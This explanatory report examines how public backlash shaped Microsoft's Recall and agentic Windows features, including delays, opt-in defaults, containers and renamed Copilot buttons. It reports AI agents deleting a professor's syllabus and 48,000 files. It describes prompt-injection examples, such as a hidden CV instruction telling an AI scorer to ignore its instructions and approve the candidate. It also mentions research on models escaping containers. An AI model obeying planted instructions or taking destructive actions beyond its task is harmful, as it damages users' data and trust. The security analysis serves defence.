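# How public distrust incidents shape the rollout of agentic AI features

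## What agentic features are and what counts as a safety change

An agentic feature is a software feature in which an AI system takes actions for the user, such as opening files, clicking buttons or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Since 2024 several large technology companies have been building such features into operating systems, phones and web browsers, where the AI can read the user's screen and files. Some of these products met public distrust, a few of them before release, and the companies then delayed, redesigned, narrowed or renamed them. It is hard to tell from company announcements whether the distrust made the products safer or only changed how companies present them. The answer depends on what can go wrong with such a feature and on what counts as a safety change.

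### From answering to acting

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder of household papers and email a list of the contents to a relative. A chatbot can only produce text, so it might suggest subfolders and draft the email, but the user would have to move the files and press send. An agentic feature moves the files and sends the email itself. The software gives the AI model a list of files or a picture of the screen, and the model outputs an action, such as a click or a command to rename a file. The software carries out the action and passes the new state of the screen back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, the company's version for Windows 11, as an agent that can "click, type and scroll like a human would".

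An agent may have already taken a bad action by the time the user reads about it, whereas a chatbot can only make a bad suggestion that somebody then has to act on.

Official definitions of agentic AI stress autonomy. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which introduces advice from six agencies in five countries, describes agents that use large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, to reason, plan, decide and act "without human intervention". That advice, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows as the parts of the system around the model. Few consumer products leave the human out entirely. Copilot Actions may ask for approval before a sensitive step, and the user can watch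 it work and take over. It is still agentic because it moves files and sends messages.

Building the assistant into the operating system lets it see and do more, because the operating system sits underneath every app, while an ordinary app mostly handles its own data. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) describes the result as a layer that selects which information the model gets, keeps what the model derives from it, authorises actions, routes data and changes with each update. The paper's example is a meeting assistant that combines calendar entries, email, drafts and inferred facts. A user may have given it permission to read the calendar, but that permission doesn't limit whether it can combine the calendar with email, or store a conclusion drawn from both and later put it in a message. Running the model on the device instead of in the cloud changes only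 where the computation happens, so it doesn't limit these uses either.

An agent's authority can also exceed what its task requires. *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktop environments for agents, notes that an agent often inherits all the privileges of the user or machine it controls, including login cookies, access keys and private documents. The folder job needs only one folder and one mail account. In the paper's measurements, an unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system) and over 100,000 files. Tasks such as browsing and coding used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files. Most of the access was unnecessary, so a company can remove much of it without making the agent useless.

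### What can go wrong

One risk comes from what the system stores. An assistant that can find last month's bank letter usually relies on a record of what has passed through the machine. The best-known example is Recall, a Windows feature that saves searchable snapshots of the screen. Recall only records and retrieves, so it is not strictly agentic, but a store like this gives any agent with access to it far more to act on and to leak. Chung and Badhe write that people who share the device, administrators, repair staff and malicious software running with ordinary permissions may also be able to read it. How much this matters depends on the user, since an abuse survivor on a shared computer has a different problem from an employee on a managed laptop. Deleting the original may not help, because text extracts, search indexes and summaries can remain.

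Prompt injection is text hidden in a document, page or screen that an AI agent mistakes for instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's AI scoring system to ignore its other instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the household folder, an invoice might contain a hidden instruction to send the bank statements to a second address. Microsoft calls one form of this cross-prompt injection, and its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that it can lead to data being stolen or malware being installed.

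Prompt injection is possible because language models don't separate instructions from data. In the agents that *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examines, which run on developers' computers, the user's request and the text of any opened file go into the same model. The model cannot tell them apart, and the software carries out its output with all the user's permissions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers could fix that by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such partition because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what the system can do rather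 than rely on filtering what it reads. David C's article also recommends that a model reading something from an outside party have no more privileges than that party. This rule is attractive, but it would stop an assistant that has just opened a stranger's invoice from sending the email the user asked for.

Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Anthropic's Claude had deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, who later recovered the files through Dropbox. Two months earlier, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, too fast for a person watching each step to intervene.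 These are anecdotes and don't show how often such mistakes happen.

The remedies for these risks have little in common. Encrypting stored screenshots doesn't protect against the hidden line in the invoice, and an injection filter would not have protected Baude's notes, which survived because a copy existed elsewhere. Anyone who claims that a feature has become "safer" therefore needs to say which risk has been reduced.

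### Distrust without a breach

A distrust incident is an event after which many users, experts or customers publicly say they do not trust a feature or its maker, whether or not anyone was harmed. It differs from a security breach, in which someone obtains data or control they should not have. A breach can stay secret for months without reducing trust in the company, and people can distrust a product before any breach, after seeing only a demonstration. A distrust incident also differs from a product simply not working, when people complain that it is slow or useless but do not necessarily fear what it will do.

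Real cases are harder to classify. Baude's story involves a malfunction and one professor's public warning, which falls short of "many". The case of the 48,000 files drew more attention, but by Fadilpašić's account Reddit commenters blamed the user, not the product. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (November 2025) described Microsoft as continuing with its plans "amidst Copilot backlash", but "backlash" can mean fear of surveillance, irritation at unwanted buttons or disappointment. Only fear of what the feature or its maker will do gives the company a reason to change the security design.

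### Six kinds of response

Companies under this sort of pressure can respond in roughly six ways. Some of the examples below had other causes and are included only to show the form each response takes.

1. New wording. In October 2026 Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows at Microsoft, called it "the OS for hybrid intelligence", as Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*, reported.
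2. A changed default. An opt-out feature is on until the user turns it off, and an opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on; Microsoft moved Recall to opt-in in 2024.
3. Narrower permissions. Microsoft's test version of Windows at first opened six personal folders to agents through a single setting, and from December 2025 asked for consent agent by agent.
4. A changed architecture. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced containers in which Windows itself, and not the AI model, enforces limits on what an agent can reach.
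5. Withdrawal or reduced scope. Microsoft held Recall back from the general launch of its new PCs in June 2024.
6. Checking by outsiders. Independent examiners reviewed how Apple provisions Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for the device.

Narrower permissions and architectural changes reduce harm most directly, because they limit what an attacker or an error can reach even while the feature is running. How much they limit it depends on the implementation. Microsoft's consent screen handles each agent separately but treats the six folders as a set, so an agent that needs only Downloads also gets access to Documents. The containers restrict only what a developer or administrator has configured them to restrict. The lighter kind isolates a single process but leaves the agent in the user's session, while a stronger kind gives it a separate account, desktop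 and clipboard. Microsoft's page mentions research on models that are learning to escape such containers, and lists a hardware-backed version as future work. Microsoft made the containers generally available in October 2026, according to its announcement, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*.

Withdrawing a feature removes its risk completely for as long as the withdrawal lasts. Turning it off by default protects only the people who leave it off, and individual users may not get to make that choice. On a shared PC, only an administrator can enable Microsoft's experimental agent setting, and it then applies to every user of the machine.

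New wording does not make the data or the device any less exposed, though a blunt warning may persuade some people not to use the feature. An outside examination helps others judge the feature, but it reduces harm only if the company fixes what the examiners find. It also covers only its stated scope. Chung and Badhe note that the Apple examination dealt with provisioning and is not evidence of how the AI service behaves.

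A change is substantive if it reduces what an attacker, an error or the company itself can do with the user's data or device, and symbolic if it changes wording, branding or stated policy without doing so. The two often occur together. For example, the event where Davuluri spoke of hybrid intelligence also featured the containers.

### Two tests for a safety change

The first test is whether someone other than the company has shown that the change reduces what can go wrong. Chung and Badhe rank evidence on four levels. The lowest is a policy assertion. The second is a documented design or a setting that outsiders can inspect, the third is a record of the system running or a completed evaluation of limited scope, and the highest is a body of tests that includes attempts to break the control and is repeated after updates. They applied this scale to four components from Apple, Google and Microsoft,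 including Recall, and nearly everything they found was on the second level, as designs on paper. Both work for Google, and they ran no tests of their own. Their scale grades evidence by what it demonstrates. The first test also considers who produced the evidence, because companies decide which of their own tests the public sees. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared what AI makers had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic had reported results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none. Published company tests are still much stronger evidence than assurances.

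The second test is whether the change would have happened without the backlash. Timing is a poor guide to this. Microsoft's per-agent consent appeared in December 2025, within weeks of the complaints about Copilot, but the company had already said in October that it would add more granular controls during the preview. That promise may itself have been partly a response to Recall's reception the year before, so the earlier date does not rule out public pressure.

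A staged rollout, in which a company releases a feature to a small group before everyone else, raises the same difficulty. One such group is the Windows Insiders, volunteers who try unfinished versions of Windows. Staging a release can look like a retreat after an outcry, but it is also routine. A new Windows Search that lets users take actions from the search box reached the last group of Insiders in mid-November 2026 (Giret, 2026, *New Windows Search Experience With Inline Actions Comes to Release Preview Insiders*) and was in the optional preview update for Windows 11 within a week (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft Releases November Preview Updates for Windows 11*). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks, so a company following that advice would stage its release even without an outcry.

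No single kind of evidence meets both tests. Case records, which arrange announcements, news reports and release notes by date, show what a company changed and the reasons it gave, but they rarely show what it would otherwise have done. A technical test can show whether a particular version withstands a particular attack, but the next update may make the result obsolete. Surveys measure trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on something. Trust can rise or fall without any change in trustworthiness, which is whether the thing deserves that reliance. People who say in surveys that they will avoid a feature also sometimes use it. Experiments can isolate what changes trust by randomly assigning people to receive, for example, an apology or an explanation after a failure, but they usually cover a short period and participants have little at stake. Studies of many companies come closest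 to meeting the second test because they can compare firms that suffered a public failure with similar firms that did not. However, most of the failures on record are data breaches and product recalls from before AI agents existed.

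## Windows from 2024 to 2026: announcements, backlash and changes of plan

Microsoft has twice faced widespread public criticism over AI in Windows. In 2024 people objected to Recall, a feature that keeps a searchable record of the user's screen. In November 2025 they objected to an announcement that Windows was becoming an "agentic OS". Microsoft changed its plans both times. It delayed and rebuilt Recall, but after the second outcry it mostly reduced the number of buttons for Copilot, its AI assistant, and kept building agents.

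### Recall from announcement to release

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as an exclusive feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computer with a chip for running AI on the device. The first Copilot+ PCs were due to go on sale on June 18 with a preview of Recall. Microsoft compared the feature to a "photographic memory" and stressed that the snapshots would stay on the machine.

Security and privacy experts were not reassured. ITPro's *Microsoft delays roll-out of Windows Recall feature after pressure from security community* describes an uproar over a feature that would continually record activity on the device, including sensitive information. Researchers who examined early copies found that other software on the PC could read the record, and The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* describes the original database as entirely unencrypted. This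 distrust arose before Microsoft had shipped Recall to customers, so it was not a response to a breach.

On June 7, 18 days after the announcement, Microsoft gave way on several points but kept the launch date. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during set-up. Users would also have to enrol in Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system that can recognise a face or fingerprint, and prove they were present before searching. Microsoft added that it had encrypted the search index and would decrypt snapshots only once the user had signed in.

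Six days later, on June 13, the company updated the same post again. Recall would no longer ship to everyone on June 18. It would go first to Windows Insiders "in the coming weeks", and to other owners of the new PCs after the Insiders had given feedback. Microsoft published a security redesign on September 27, released the preview to Insiders in November, about five months after the June 13 update, and made Recall generally available in April 2025. Windows Central's *You won*, an early 2026 report on Microsoft's plans, says the postponement lasted an entire year, but the general release came about ten months after the planned launch.

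### Why Microsoft delayed Recall

Microsoft attributed the changes to feedback. In its June 7 post, the company said it had "heard a clear signal" that it could make Recall easier to choose and its safeguards stronger. It also said people would have to trust such a feature to get its full value. The post does not cite any researcher, regulator or politician as a reason. That omission is weak evidence that they had no influence, since a company has little to gain from crediting its critics by name.

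The details of the changes suggest that security researchers influenced them. General anger about surveillance could explain the new default, but probably not the decisions to encrypt the search index and tie decryption to the user's sign-in. Those measures address the researchers' finding that other programs could read the stored record. ITPro's headline also attributes the delay to pressure from the security community. The two causes overlap, though, because the press reported the researchers' findings, which gave the public a specific flaw to be angry about.

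The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said within days of the announcement that it was making inquiries with Microsoft about Recall's safeguards. A regulator's questions can lead a company to change its plans before any formal order. Switching to opt-in is the sort of change a data protection authority would welcome, and ordinary critics wanted it too. The inquiry may well have added to the pressure on Microsoft, but its effect can't be separated from theirs by timing or subject.

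The timing of the second decision is a stronger coincidence. Microsoft postponed Recall on June 13, the day its president, Brad Smith, testified to the US House Homeland Security Committee about the company's security failures, above all a 2023 intrusion into the email of US government officials. A company defending its security record in Congress had an obvious reason not to release a product five days later if researchers had just found security flaws in it. The June 13 update does not mention the hearing, but it does mention a May 3 pledge that security was Microsoft's top priority, and the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that predates Recall. So Microsoft itself connected Recall to its wider security troubles, even if the hearing did not decide the date.

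The launch may simply have been postponed because the engineers needed more time. Only 11 days separated the June 7 promises from the planned launch, and the full redesign did not appear until late September. If so, the researchers probably influenced the postponement more than the politicians did, because the researchers had shown how much work remained.

There is less evidence of pressure from business customers. In its post, Microsoft assured employers that their IT administrators could disable snapshots, and assured employees that administrators could not enable snapshots on their behalf. Both points would matter to a company deciding whether to buy the new PCs. However, Microsoft described them as part of the existing design rather than listing them among the changes.

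Even if my reading of the dates is wrong, Microsoft would probably have shipped Recall with weaker protections without the criticism. It had set a launch date, finished its announcement and designed a set-up process, then publicly changed its plans and said feedback was the reason. How to divide the credit remains uncertain. The researchers' findings best explain what Microsoft changed, while the publicity and the hearing may explain why it acted so fast.

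### The "agentic OS" post

Ordinary Windows users became aware of Microsoft's plans for agents in the autumn of 2025. That May, the company had announced a version of Copilot Actions that could book a restaurant table or order groceries on the web. In October, it previewed to Windows Insiders only an experimental mode that would work directly on files on the PC.

On November 10 Pavan Davuluri, the president of Windows, posted on X that "Windows is evolving into an agentic OS". He was advertising his session at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference for business and technical customers. The Stack (2025) counted more than 400 replies, almost all critical and some very aggressive, before Davuluri turned off comments. Windows Central later wrote of thousands of negative replies. Neither outlet explains how it counted, but Windows Central may have included other threads, since a similar argument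 was under way on Reddit.

The critics were clearly numerous, but their objections are harder to pin down. One of the most prominent was Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a publication for software developers. He saw no reason for developers to consider Windows given the "weird direction" it was taking. Davuluri answered that Microsoft had work to do on everyday usability, from inconsistent dialogs to the experience of expert users, and that the comments he had read focused on "reliability, performance, ease of use and more". That summary suited him as the person running Windows, because it turned an objection to the company's direction into a list of repairs. Still, Orosz was complaining about Windows as a place to work, not about what an agent might do to somebody's files.

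Microsoft's marketing made matters worse that week. On November 12 the official Windows account, which has roughly 8.5 million followers, posted a video in which an influencer asked Copilot for help making text larger. According to The Stack, Copilot took no action itself and steered the user into enlarging the whole display, although Windows has an accessibility setting for text size. Viewers could conclude that the assistant was incompetent even if they didn't think it was dangerous.

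Coverage of personal folders dealt more directly with fear of what agents might do. In November, Windows Latest and other outlets reported on the setting that gave agents access to six personal folders. Microsoft's support page described the feature as experimental, and only Insiders could get it, so few people were exposed to it. The coverage still gave readers a specific reason for distrust, which the slogan about an agentic OS had not. Per-agent consent followed in December, but Microsoft had promised finer controls before the coverage began.

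The company's direction did not change immediately. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), published eight days after Davuluri's post, described Windows as "the canvas for AI" and people choosing agents to perform tasks for them. The conference programme had more than 300 sessions involving Copilot. Nobody could have reorganised a conference of that size in a week, so the following months are a better test of whether Microsoft was listening.

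### The reported pause and the March letter

The first sign of a retreat came early in 2026, when Windows Central, citing unnamed sources familiar with Microsoft's plans, reported that the company was re-evaluating its AI strategy for Windows 11. The sources said Microsoft had paused work on new Copilot buttons for the apps that come with Windows and was reviewing existing ones in Notepad and Paint. They also said Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea further, possibly under another name, though Windows Central said the name change was unconfirmed.

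Other items on the same list were going ahead as planned, including the agent workspace (a separate environment in which an agent carries out its tasks), semantic search, and the tools that let developers build AI into their own apps. Windows Central told readers in its headline that they had won, but it also reported that work on the technology behind the buttons, including agents, was unaffected.

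A second account, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026), mentions reporting in January that Microsoft was reconsidering some Copilot integrations and rethinking Recall. It adds little independent evidence, because Huculak also writes for Windows Central and the two accounts agree so closely that they may rest on the same sources.

On March 20, 2026, Microsoft confirmed part of this in a letter from Davuluri to Windows Insiders, 130 days after the "agentic OS" post. THE Journal's *Microsoft Scales Back Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* reports that Davuluri grouped his promises under performance, reliability and "craft". Microsoft would reduce crashes, speed up File Explorer, make updates less disruptive and let people move the taskbar to the top or sides of the screen. It would also reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting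 with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad.

Davuluri's letter confirmed the cutback in buttons, but THE Journal's account of it doesn't mention Recall having failed. That claim still rests on unnamed sources, as does the most direct statement about motive. heise's *Microsoft turns Copilot in Notepad into Writing Tools* reports Microsoft's confirmation that it would place AI more carefully, but attributes to sources in March the claim that this was part of a larger effort to answer criticism of Windows as bloated and getting worse. Davuluri came close to saying so himself when he wrote that Windows "is as much yours as it is ours". Before publishing the letter, he had met a small group of Insiders in Seattle, the first of several such meetings.

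The promises have little to do with the safety of agents. A movable taskbar and a faster File Explorer address complaints that Windows was neglected, but they don't protect users from a hidden instruction in a document or an agent with access to more folders than it needs. Davuluri had read the November replies as complaints about quality, so in March he promised to improve it. Microsoft delivered much of what he promised. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft spent 2026 fixing Windows 11*, counts taskbar positioning, better performance and new recovery tools among the year's most important changes.

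### Were the Copilot buttons removed or renamed?

Microsoft did both, depending on the app. It removed the Copilot integration from Snipping Tool, which captures images of the screen. The Copilot button used to appear after the user selected part of the screen, and users could not switch it off. In April, Windows Latest's *Microsoft removes the Copilot branding throughout Notepad* (2026) found that the button had disappeared even from the regular version of the app.

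Microsoft renamed Notepad's Copilot menu "writing tools" and replaced the colourful logo with a pen icon. Engadget's *Microsoft starts removing unnecessary Copilot buttons in Windows 11* describes the tools as still powered by AI and nearly identical to the old ones, and Windows Central's *Microsoft finally begins removing Copilot from Notepad on Windows 11* also found the same functions under the new label. Members of the Insider programme had the change by April 9, and Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11* (2026) reported that it had reached other users by April 26.

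The Notepad change was almost purely symbolic, and it may even have made the feature slightly harder to refuse. Notepad's settings used to have a section headed "AI Features", where users could turn Copilot off. Microsoft removed the references to AI from the settings and moved the switch to "Advanced features". Users can still turn the feature off, but they now have to know that "writing tools" means AI and that the switch is under a heading that doesn't mention it.

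Removing the Snipping Tool button closed one route by which a picture of the screen could reach Copilot, but the reduction was small because the user had to press the button first. Neither app had an agent acting on the user's behalf. Windows Latest observed in April that Davuluri's phrase about "unnecessary" entry points left Microsoft free to remove a button, rename it or move it deeper into the settings. Any of these would satisfy the promise, which is a reason to check such promises app by app.

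The same pattern appeared in hardware in September. Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label*, reported that a Microsoft vice-president had confirmed that new Surface computers would no longer carry the name Copilot+ PC, though they would still support all the associated features. Coverage of Microsoft's October event still used the label for this class of machine.

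### Agents go ahead

On June 2, 2026, 74 days after the letter, Microsoft opened Build, its developer conference, with a long list of products for agents. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Recasts Windows as a Platform for AI Agents at Build 2026* (2026) concluded that the company saw agentic AI as a core shift in Windows rather than another layer of Copilot. The agents could create apps, run workflows and issue shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

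Most of this was for programmers. Microsoft (2026) listed packaged knowledge to help agents build Windows apps, and an "Intelligent Terminal", a version of the command window with a built-in agent. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the agent can read the output of the user's commands, so it already has the context to explain an error and suggest what to do next. Microsoft released the terminal as an experiment, separate from the standard one. Developers had been vocal critics in November, yet Microsoft offered more agents to them first. Presumably it judged that they objected less to AI itself than to badly made AI in Notepad.

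Microsoft then set out its consumer plans in the autumn. Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*, reported that at IFA, the Berlin electronics fair, the company said it wanted AI deeper inside Windows even as it removed or renamed some Copilot buttons. On September 25, Microsoft relaunched Copilot as a single, simpler assistant. Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, called the relaunch a strategic reset that put Copilot at the core of the company's long-term plans.

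*Everything announced at Microsoft's Windows and Surface event* (Holt, 2026), published by Engadget, summarised the October 7 Windows event as a showcase of agentic features. Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, gave the example of a user doing their taxes. *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Copilot would find all the necessary files across the laptop by itself, without using the cloud. To do this, it would have to search widely, which requires much more access than a button in Notepad does, and tax papers are among the most sensitive documents most people own.

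The tax example described a feature that Microsoft had not yet released. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that Microsoft expected to begin releasing the new Copilot functions "in the coming months", and that Copilot would act on local files with the user's permission. A link between Copilot and Windows Search would be opt-in and start in selected markets. Microsoft did release the containers for agents that day, and the agents that already supported them included OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot.

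In November, an optional update brought ordinary users the new Windows Search, which offered a milder kind of action. Later that month, Abhijith M B (2026) noted in *Really, really nervous* that Microsoft was still bringing agents to Windows 11 while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, was warning that AI capable of improving AI was dangerous. His warning was about AI research and evidently did not extend to an assistant that sorts files.

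### Context Vault and the future of Recall

Microsoft made no announcement in the months that followed about the review of Recall that Windows Central's sources had described. In October 2026, however, Windows Latest found an unlisted Microsoft Store page for an app called Context Vault, codenamed Project Pantheon. Huculak describes the app as a searchable memory that the user fills by hand. People can save web pages, files, screenshots, copied text, audio and video, sort them into collections, and ask an AI model questions about them.

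Unlike Recall, Context Vault takes no automatic snapshots and has to be installed separately from Windows. Critics of Recall had asked for both differences. A bank statement on the screen stays out of the vault unless the user puts it there. But users must remember to save things, which makes the vault somewhat less useful as a memory aid.

The tested version of Context Vault collects less data than Recall but may share more. Recall processes its snapshots only on the device, while Context Vault could use AI models in the cloud and included a connector that let other companies' tools, such as Anthropic's Claude and the coding app Cursor, read what the user had saved. Windows Latest reported that Microsoft had considered encryption, Windows Hello protection and access controls for each app, but Huculak points out that the company had not confirmed any of them for a public release.

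Microsoft had also not confirmed that it would release Context Vault or that the app was connected with Recall. Huculak saw no evidence that it would replace Recall. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* still presented Context Vault as a more limited take on the same idea and found the first reactions rather negative. This suggests that some people dislike any kind of AI memory, regardless of how it collects material.

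A different report followed on November 9, when the German article *Windows 11* (2026) stated that Microsoft apparently planned to roll Recall out more widely after some changes. If that is right, the company was improving Recall while also testing a hand-filled alternative. That would be normal in software development and would fit the January reports that Microsoft wanted to keep the concept. Like those reports, however, the plan was unconfirmed. Recall was still available on Copilot+ PCs in late 2026, two and a half years after its announcement.

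### Which pressure caused the changes of 2026

Public anger is the best explanation for the cut in Copilot buttons. People had complained about the buttons, the March letter went to the volunteers who test Windows, and both Microsoft's wording and the unnamed sources support this explanation. Herrera also mentions many early complaints about Copilot's constant presence in Windows. Neither Windows Central nor THE Journal mentions a regulator or legislature in its account of the retreat, in contrast with Recall.

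Memory use was probably a second reason, at least by the end of the year. In late November Windows Latest reported that Microsoft was removing Microsoft 365 apps, full of Copilot features, that it had installed on people's PCs without being asked. Microsoft said the apps used too much memory and "came at a very high cost". Users had also complained about slow computers, so memory use and user anger overlap as reasons. But Microsoft might have removed some of the apps to save memory even if nobody had objected to the AI.

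Business customers are a likelier cause of the containers than the replies to Davuluri's post, few of which seem to have been about containment. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, addressed organisations that need to set policy for agents and to tell an agent's activity apart from an employee's. Redmond Channel Partner had already noted in June that the new agents would operate within controls set by a company's administrators. Herrera describes Microsoft as having turned from general consumer AI towards business customers, who can refuse a product until it meets their security rules. Millward adds that publicly known cases of agents going wrong had probably made users think about the subject. The link to business customers is an inference from whom the product serves, though, and Microsoft has not published what its customers asked for.

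Microsoft kept its agents because of competition. According to Herrera, it was trying to find its place while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic led in building the most advanced models, and it had Windows, which they did not. Microsoft could easily satisfy complaints about buttons, but giving up agents in Windows would have meant giving up its main advantage, and critics never came close to forcing it to do that.

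The backlash against Recall may also have led Microsoft to make concessions in advance on later features. In 2024 Microsoft first planned to give users a weaker choice about Recall at set-up, then changed the plan under pressure. By 2026 it was announcing the link between Copilot and Search as opt-in from the start, and heise reported that new AI functions in Windows were to remain optional. If Microsoft did this because it expected an outcry, a record of complaints and responses understates the effect of the first backlash. But Microsoft's designers might have chosen opt-in anyway for a feature that reads personal files.

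Microsoft did not regain goodwill quickly. When it cut back more AI features in October, TechRadar's *This is how Linux goes mainstream* reported that an executive's remark about AI helping the Windows design team was poorly received on social media and overshadowed the news.

The table lists the main events, what followed each one, and how much time passed in between. A short gap does not by itself show that the event caused the response.

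| Event | Response | Time elapsed | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall announced, May 20, 2024 | Off by default, with sign-in and more encryption, June 7 | 18 days | Changed default; promised change of architecture |
| Recall announced, May 20, 2024 | Held back from the June 18 launch, June 13 | 24 days | Withdrawal, then staged rollout |
| Recall announced, May 20, 2024 | Security redesign published, September 27 | 130 days | Changed architecture |
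| Recall announced, May 20, 2024 | Insider preview, November 2024; general release, April 2025 | About 6 and 11 months | Staged rollout |
| Coverage of agents' access to folders, November 2025 | Consent agent by agent, December 2025 | Weeks | Narrower permissions, promised in October |
| "Agentic OS" post, November 10, 2025 | Pause on new Copilot buttons and review of Recall, January 2026, from unnamed sources | About 2 months | Reduced scope, partly confirmed in March |
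| "Agentic OS" post, November 10, 2025 | Letter on performance, reliability and fewer Copilot buttons, March 20, 2026 | 130 days | Stated policy; reduced scope |
| March letter, 2026 | Copilot button gone from Snipping Tool by April 9 | Within 20 days | Reduced scope |
| March letter, 2026 | Notepad's Copilot menu renamed, April 2026 | 20 days for Insiders, 37 for others | New wording |
| "Agentic OS" post, November 10, 2025 | Copilot+ PC name dropped from new Surface computers, September 2026 | About 10 months | New wording |
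| "Agentic OS" post, November 10, 2025 | Containers for agents generally available, October 7, 2026 | About 11 months | Changed architecture, probably for business customers |
| Recall announced, May 20, 2024 | Context Vault found in testing, October 2026 | 29 months | Narrower collection; no confirmed link to Recall |

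## What changed in the Windows software, and what independent tests found

Recall is the best case for judging whether Microsoft's changes protected users, because outsiders examined the software before and after the redesign. They found that Microsoft now guards the stored record well, but malicious software can still copy the record once its owner has unlocked it. Agents in Windows had several safeguards from their first preview, but outsiders have tested them much less.

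### Recall as first built

The first version of Recall took a picture of the screen every five seconds, as Brinkmann explained in *TotalRecall* (2024). Software on the PC then extracted the text from each picture and stored it in an ordinary SQLite file, a database format that free programs can open. A search for a plumber's name would bring up the email, web page or chat where it had appeared. Recall was on by default, and users could turn it off only after setting up the PC.

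Microsoft's main assurance was that the data stayed on the device. Fortune (2024) quoted a company statement that neither Microsoft nor anyone without access to the PC could see the data, and that it had the same protection as other data on the PC. This was poor protection for a file that might hold months of email, messages and bank pages, because Windows lets a program open most files belonging to the user who started it. A photo editor can open the user's tax returns, and so can a malicious program the user installed by mistake.

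Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported that early testers had shown that stealing any user's database and screenshots was trivially easy, even without administrator rights. Recall also did almost nothing to remove sensitive details from what it stored.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, tried the most likely attack by running a readily available infostealer, a kind of malware that copies valuable data and sends it to a criminal, on a PC with Recall. Microsoft's own security product detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to begin its automatic response, and by then Beaumont's Recall data had been stolen. This was only one run on one machine, but it is evidence against the obvious objection that antivirus software would stop the theft in time. Willison (2024), a programmer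 who quoted the result on his blog, noted that malware now had a single file to target.

In another post, Beaumont observed that Recall skipped copy-protected films but recorded WhatsApp messages and financial records. Microsoft evidently could exclude some content but had not extended this to private content.

Alexander Hagenah, an executive at the Swiss stock exchange operator SIX, released a free tool called TotalRecall that searched the whole database. It let anyone with an early copy of the software check the weakness Beaumont had described.

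Some commentators thought the alarm was exaggerated. *Microsoft, Please Address the Recall Concerns Immediately*, published on the news site Thurrott in 2024, argued that claims of easy hacking could be readily debunked and blamed Microsoft mainly for failing to document its security. The tests were limited because they used unreleased software, and Beaumont ran Recall on a PC without the AI chip it was meant to require. In its June 2024 post, Microsoft listed further protections that every Copilot+ PC would have, including a security processor and a more secure form of Windows Hello. These mainly protect passwords, keys and sign-in, and would not have stopped a program from opening an unencrypted file that belonged to the person running it. Microsoft soon encrypted the file.

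### The redesign, part by part

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described the new version in September. Microsoft made Recall opt-in and let users remove it from Windows altogether. But an opt-in choice protects people less when the company presses them to say yes. The Register's *Tested* (2025) found that set-up on many new PCs included a screen encouraging buyers to enable Recall.

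Microsoft also encrypted each snapshot with a separate key, and encrypted the search index because it can reveal private information from the snapshots. The keys depend on the PC's security chip and the owner's Windows Hello identity, so another person with an account on the same PC cannot decrypt the snapshots.

The keys stay inside an enclave, an area of memory that other software cannot read. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, isolates the enclave even from administrators and the core of Windows. Recall decrypts and searches the snapshots there.

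In an interview for SecurityWeek's *Controversial Windows Recall AI Search Tool Returns*, David Weston, a vice-president at Microsoft, compared the face or fingerprint check before a Recall search to a password manager. Access is temporary, and Recall clears the data from memory when the session ends or times out. It also limits how quickly a program can send requests. After set-up, people can also use a PIN, so that a broken camera does not lock them out of their history.

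Recall has a filter, on by default, that is meant to keep passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers out of what it saves. It also leaves out private browsing windows in supported browsers, and users can exclude particular apps and websites.

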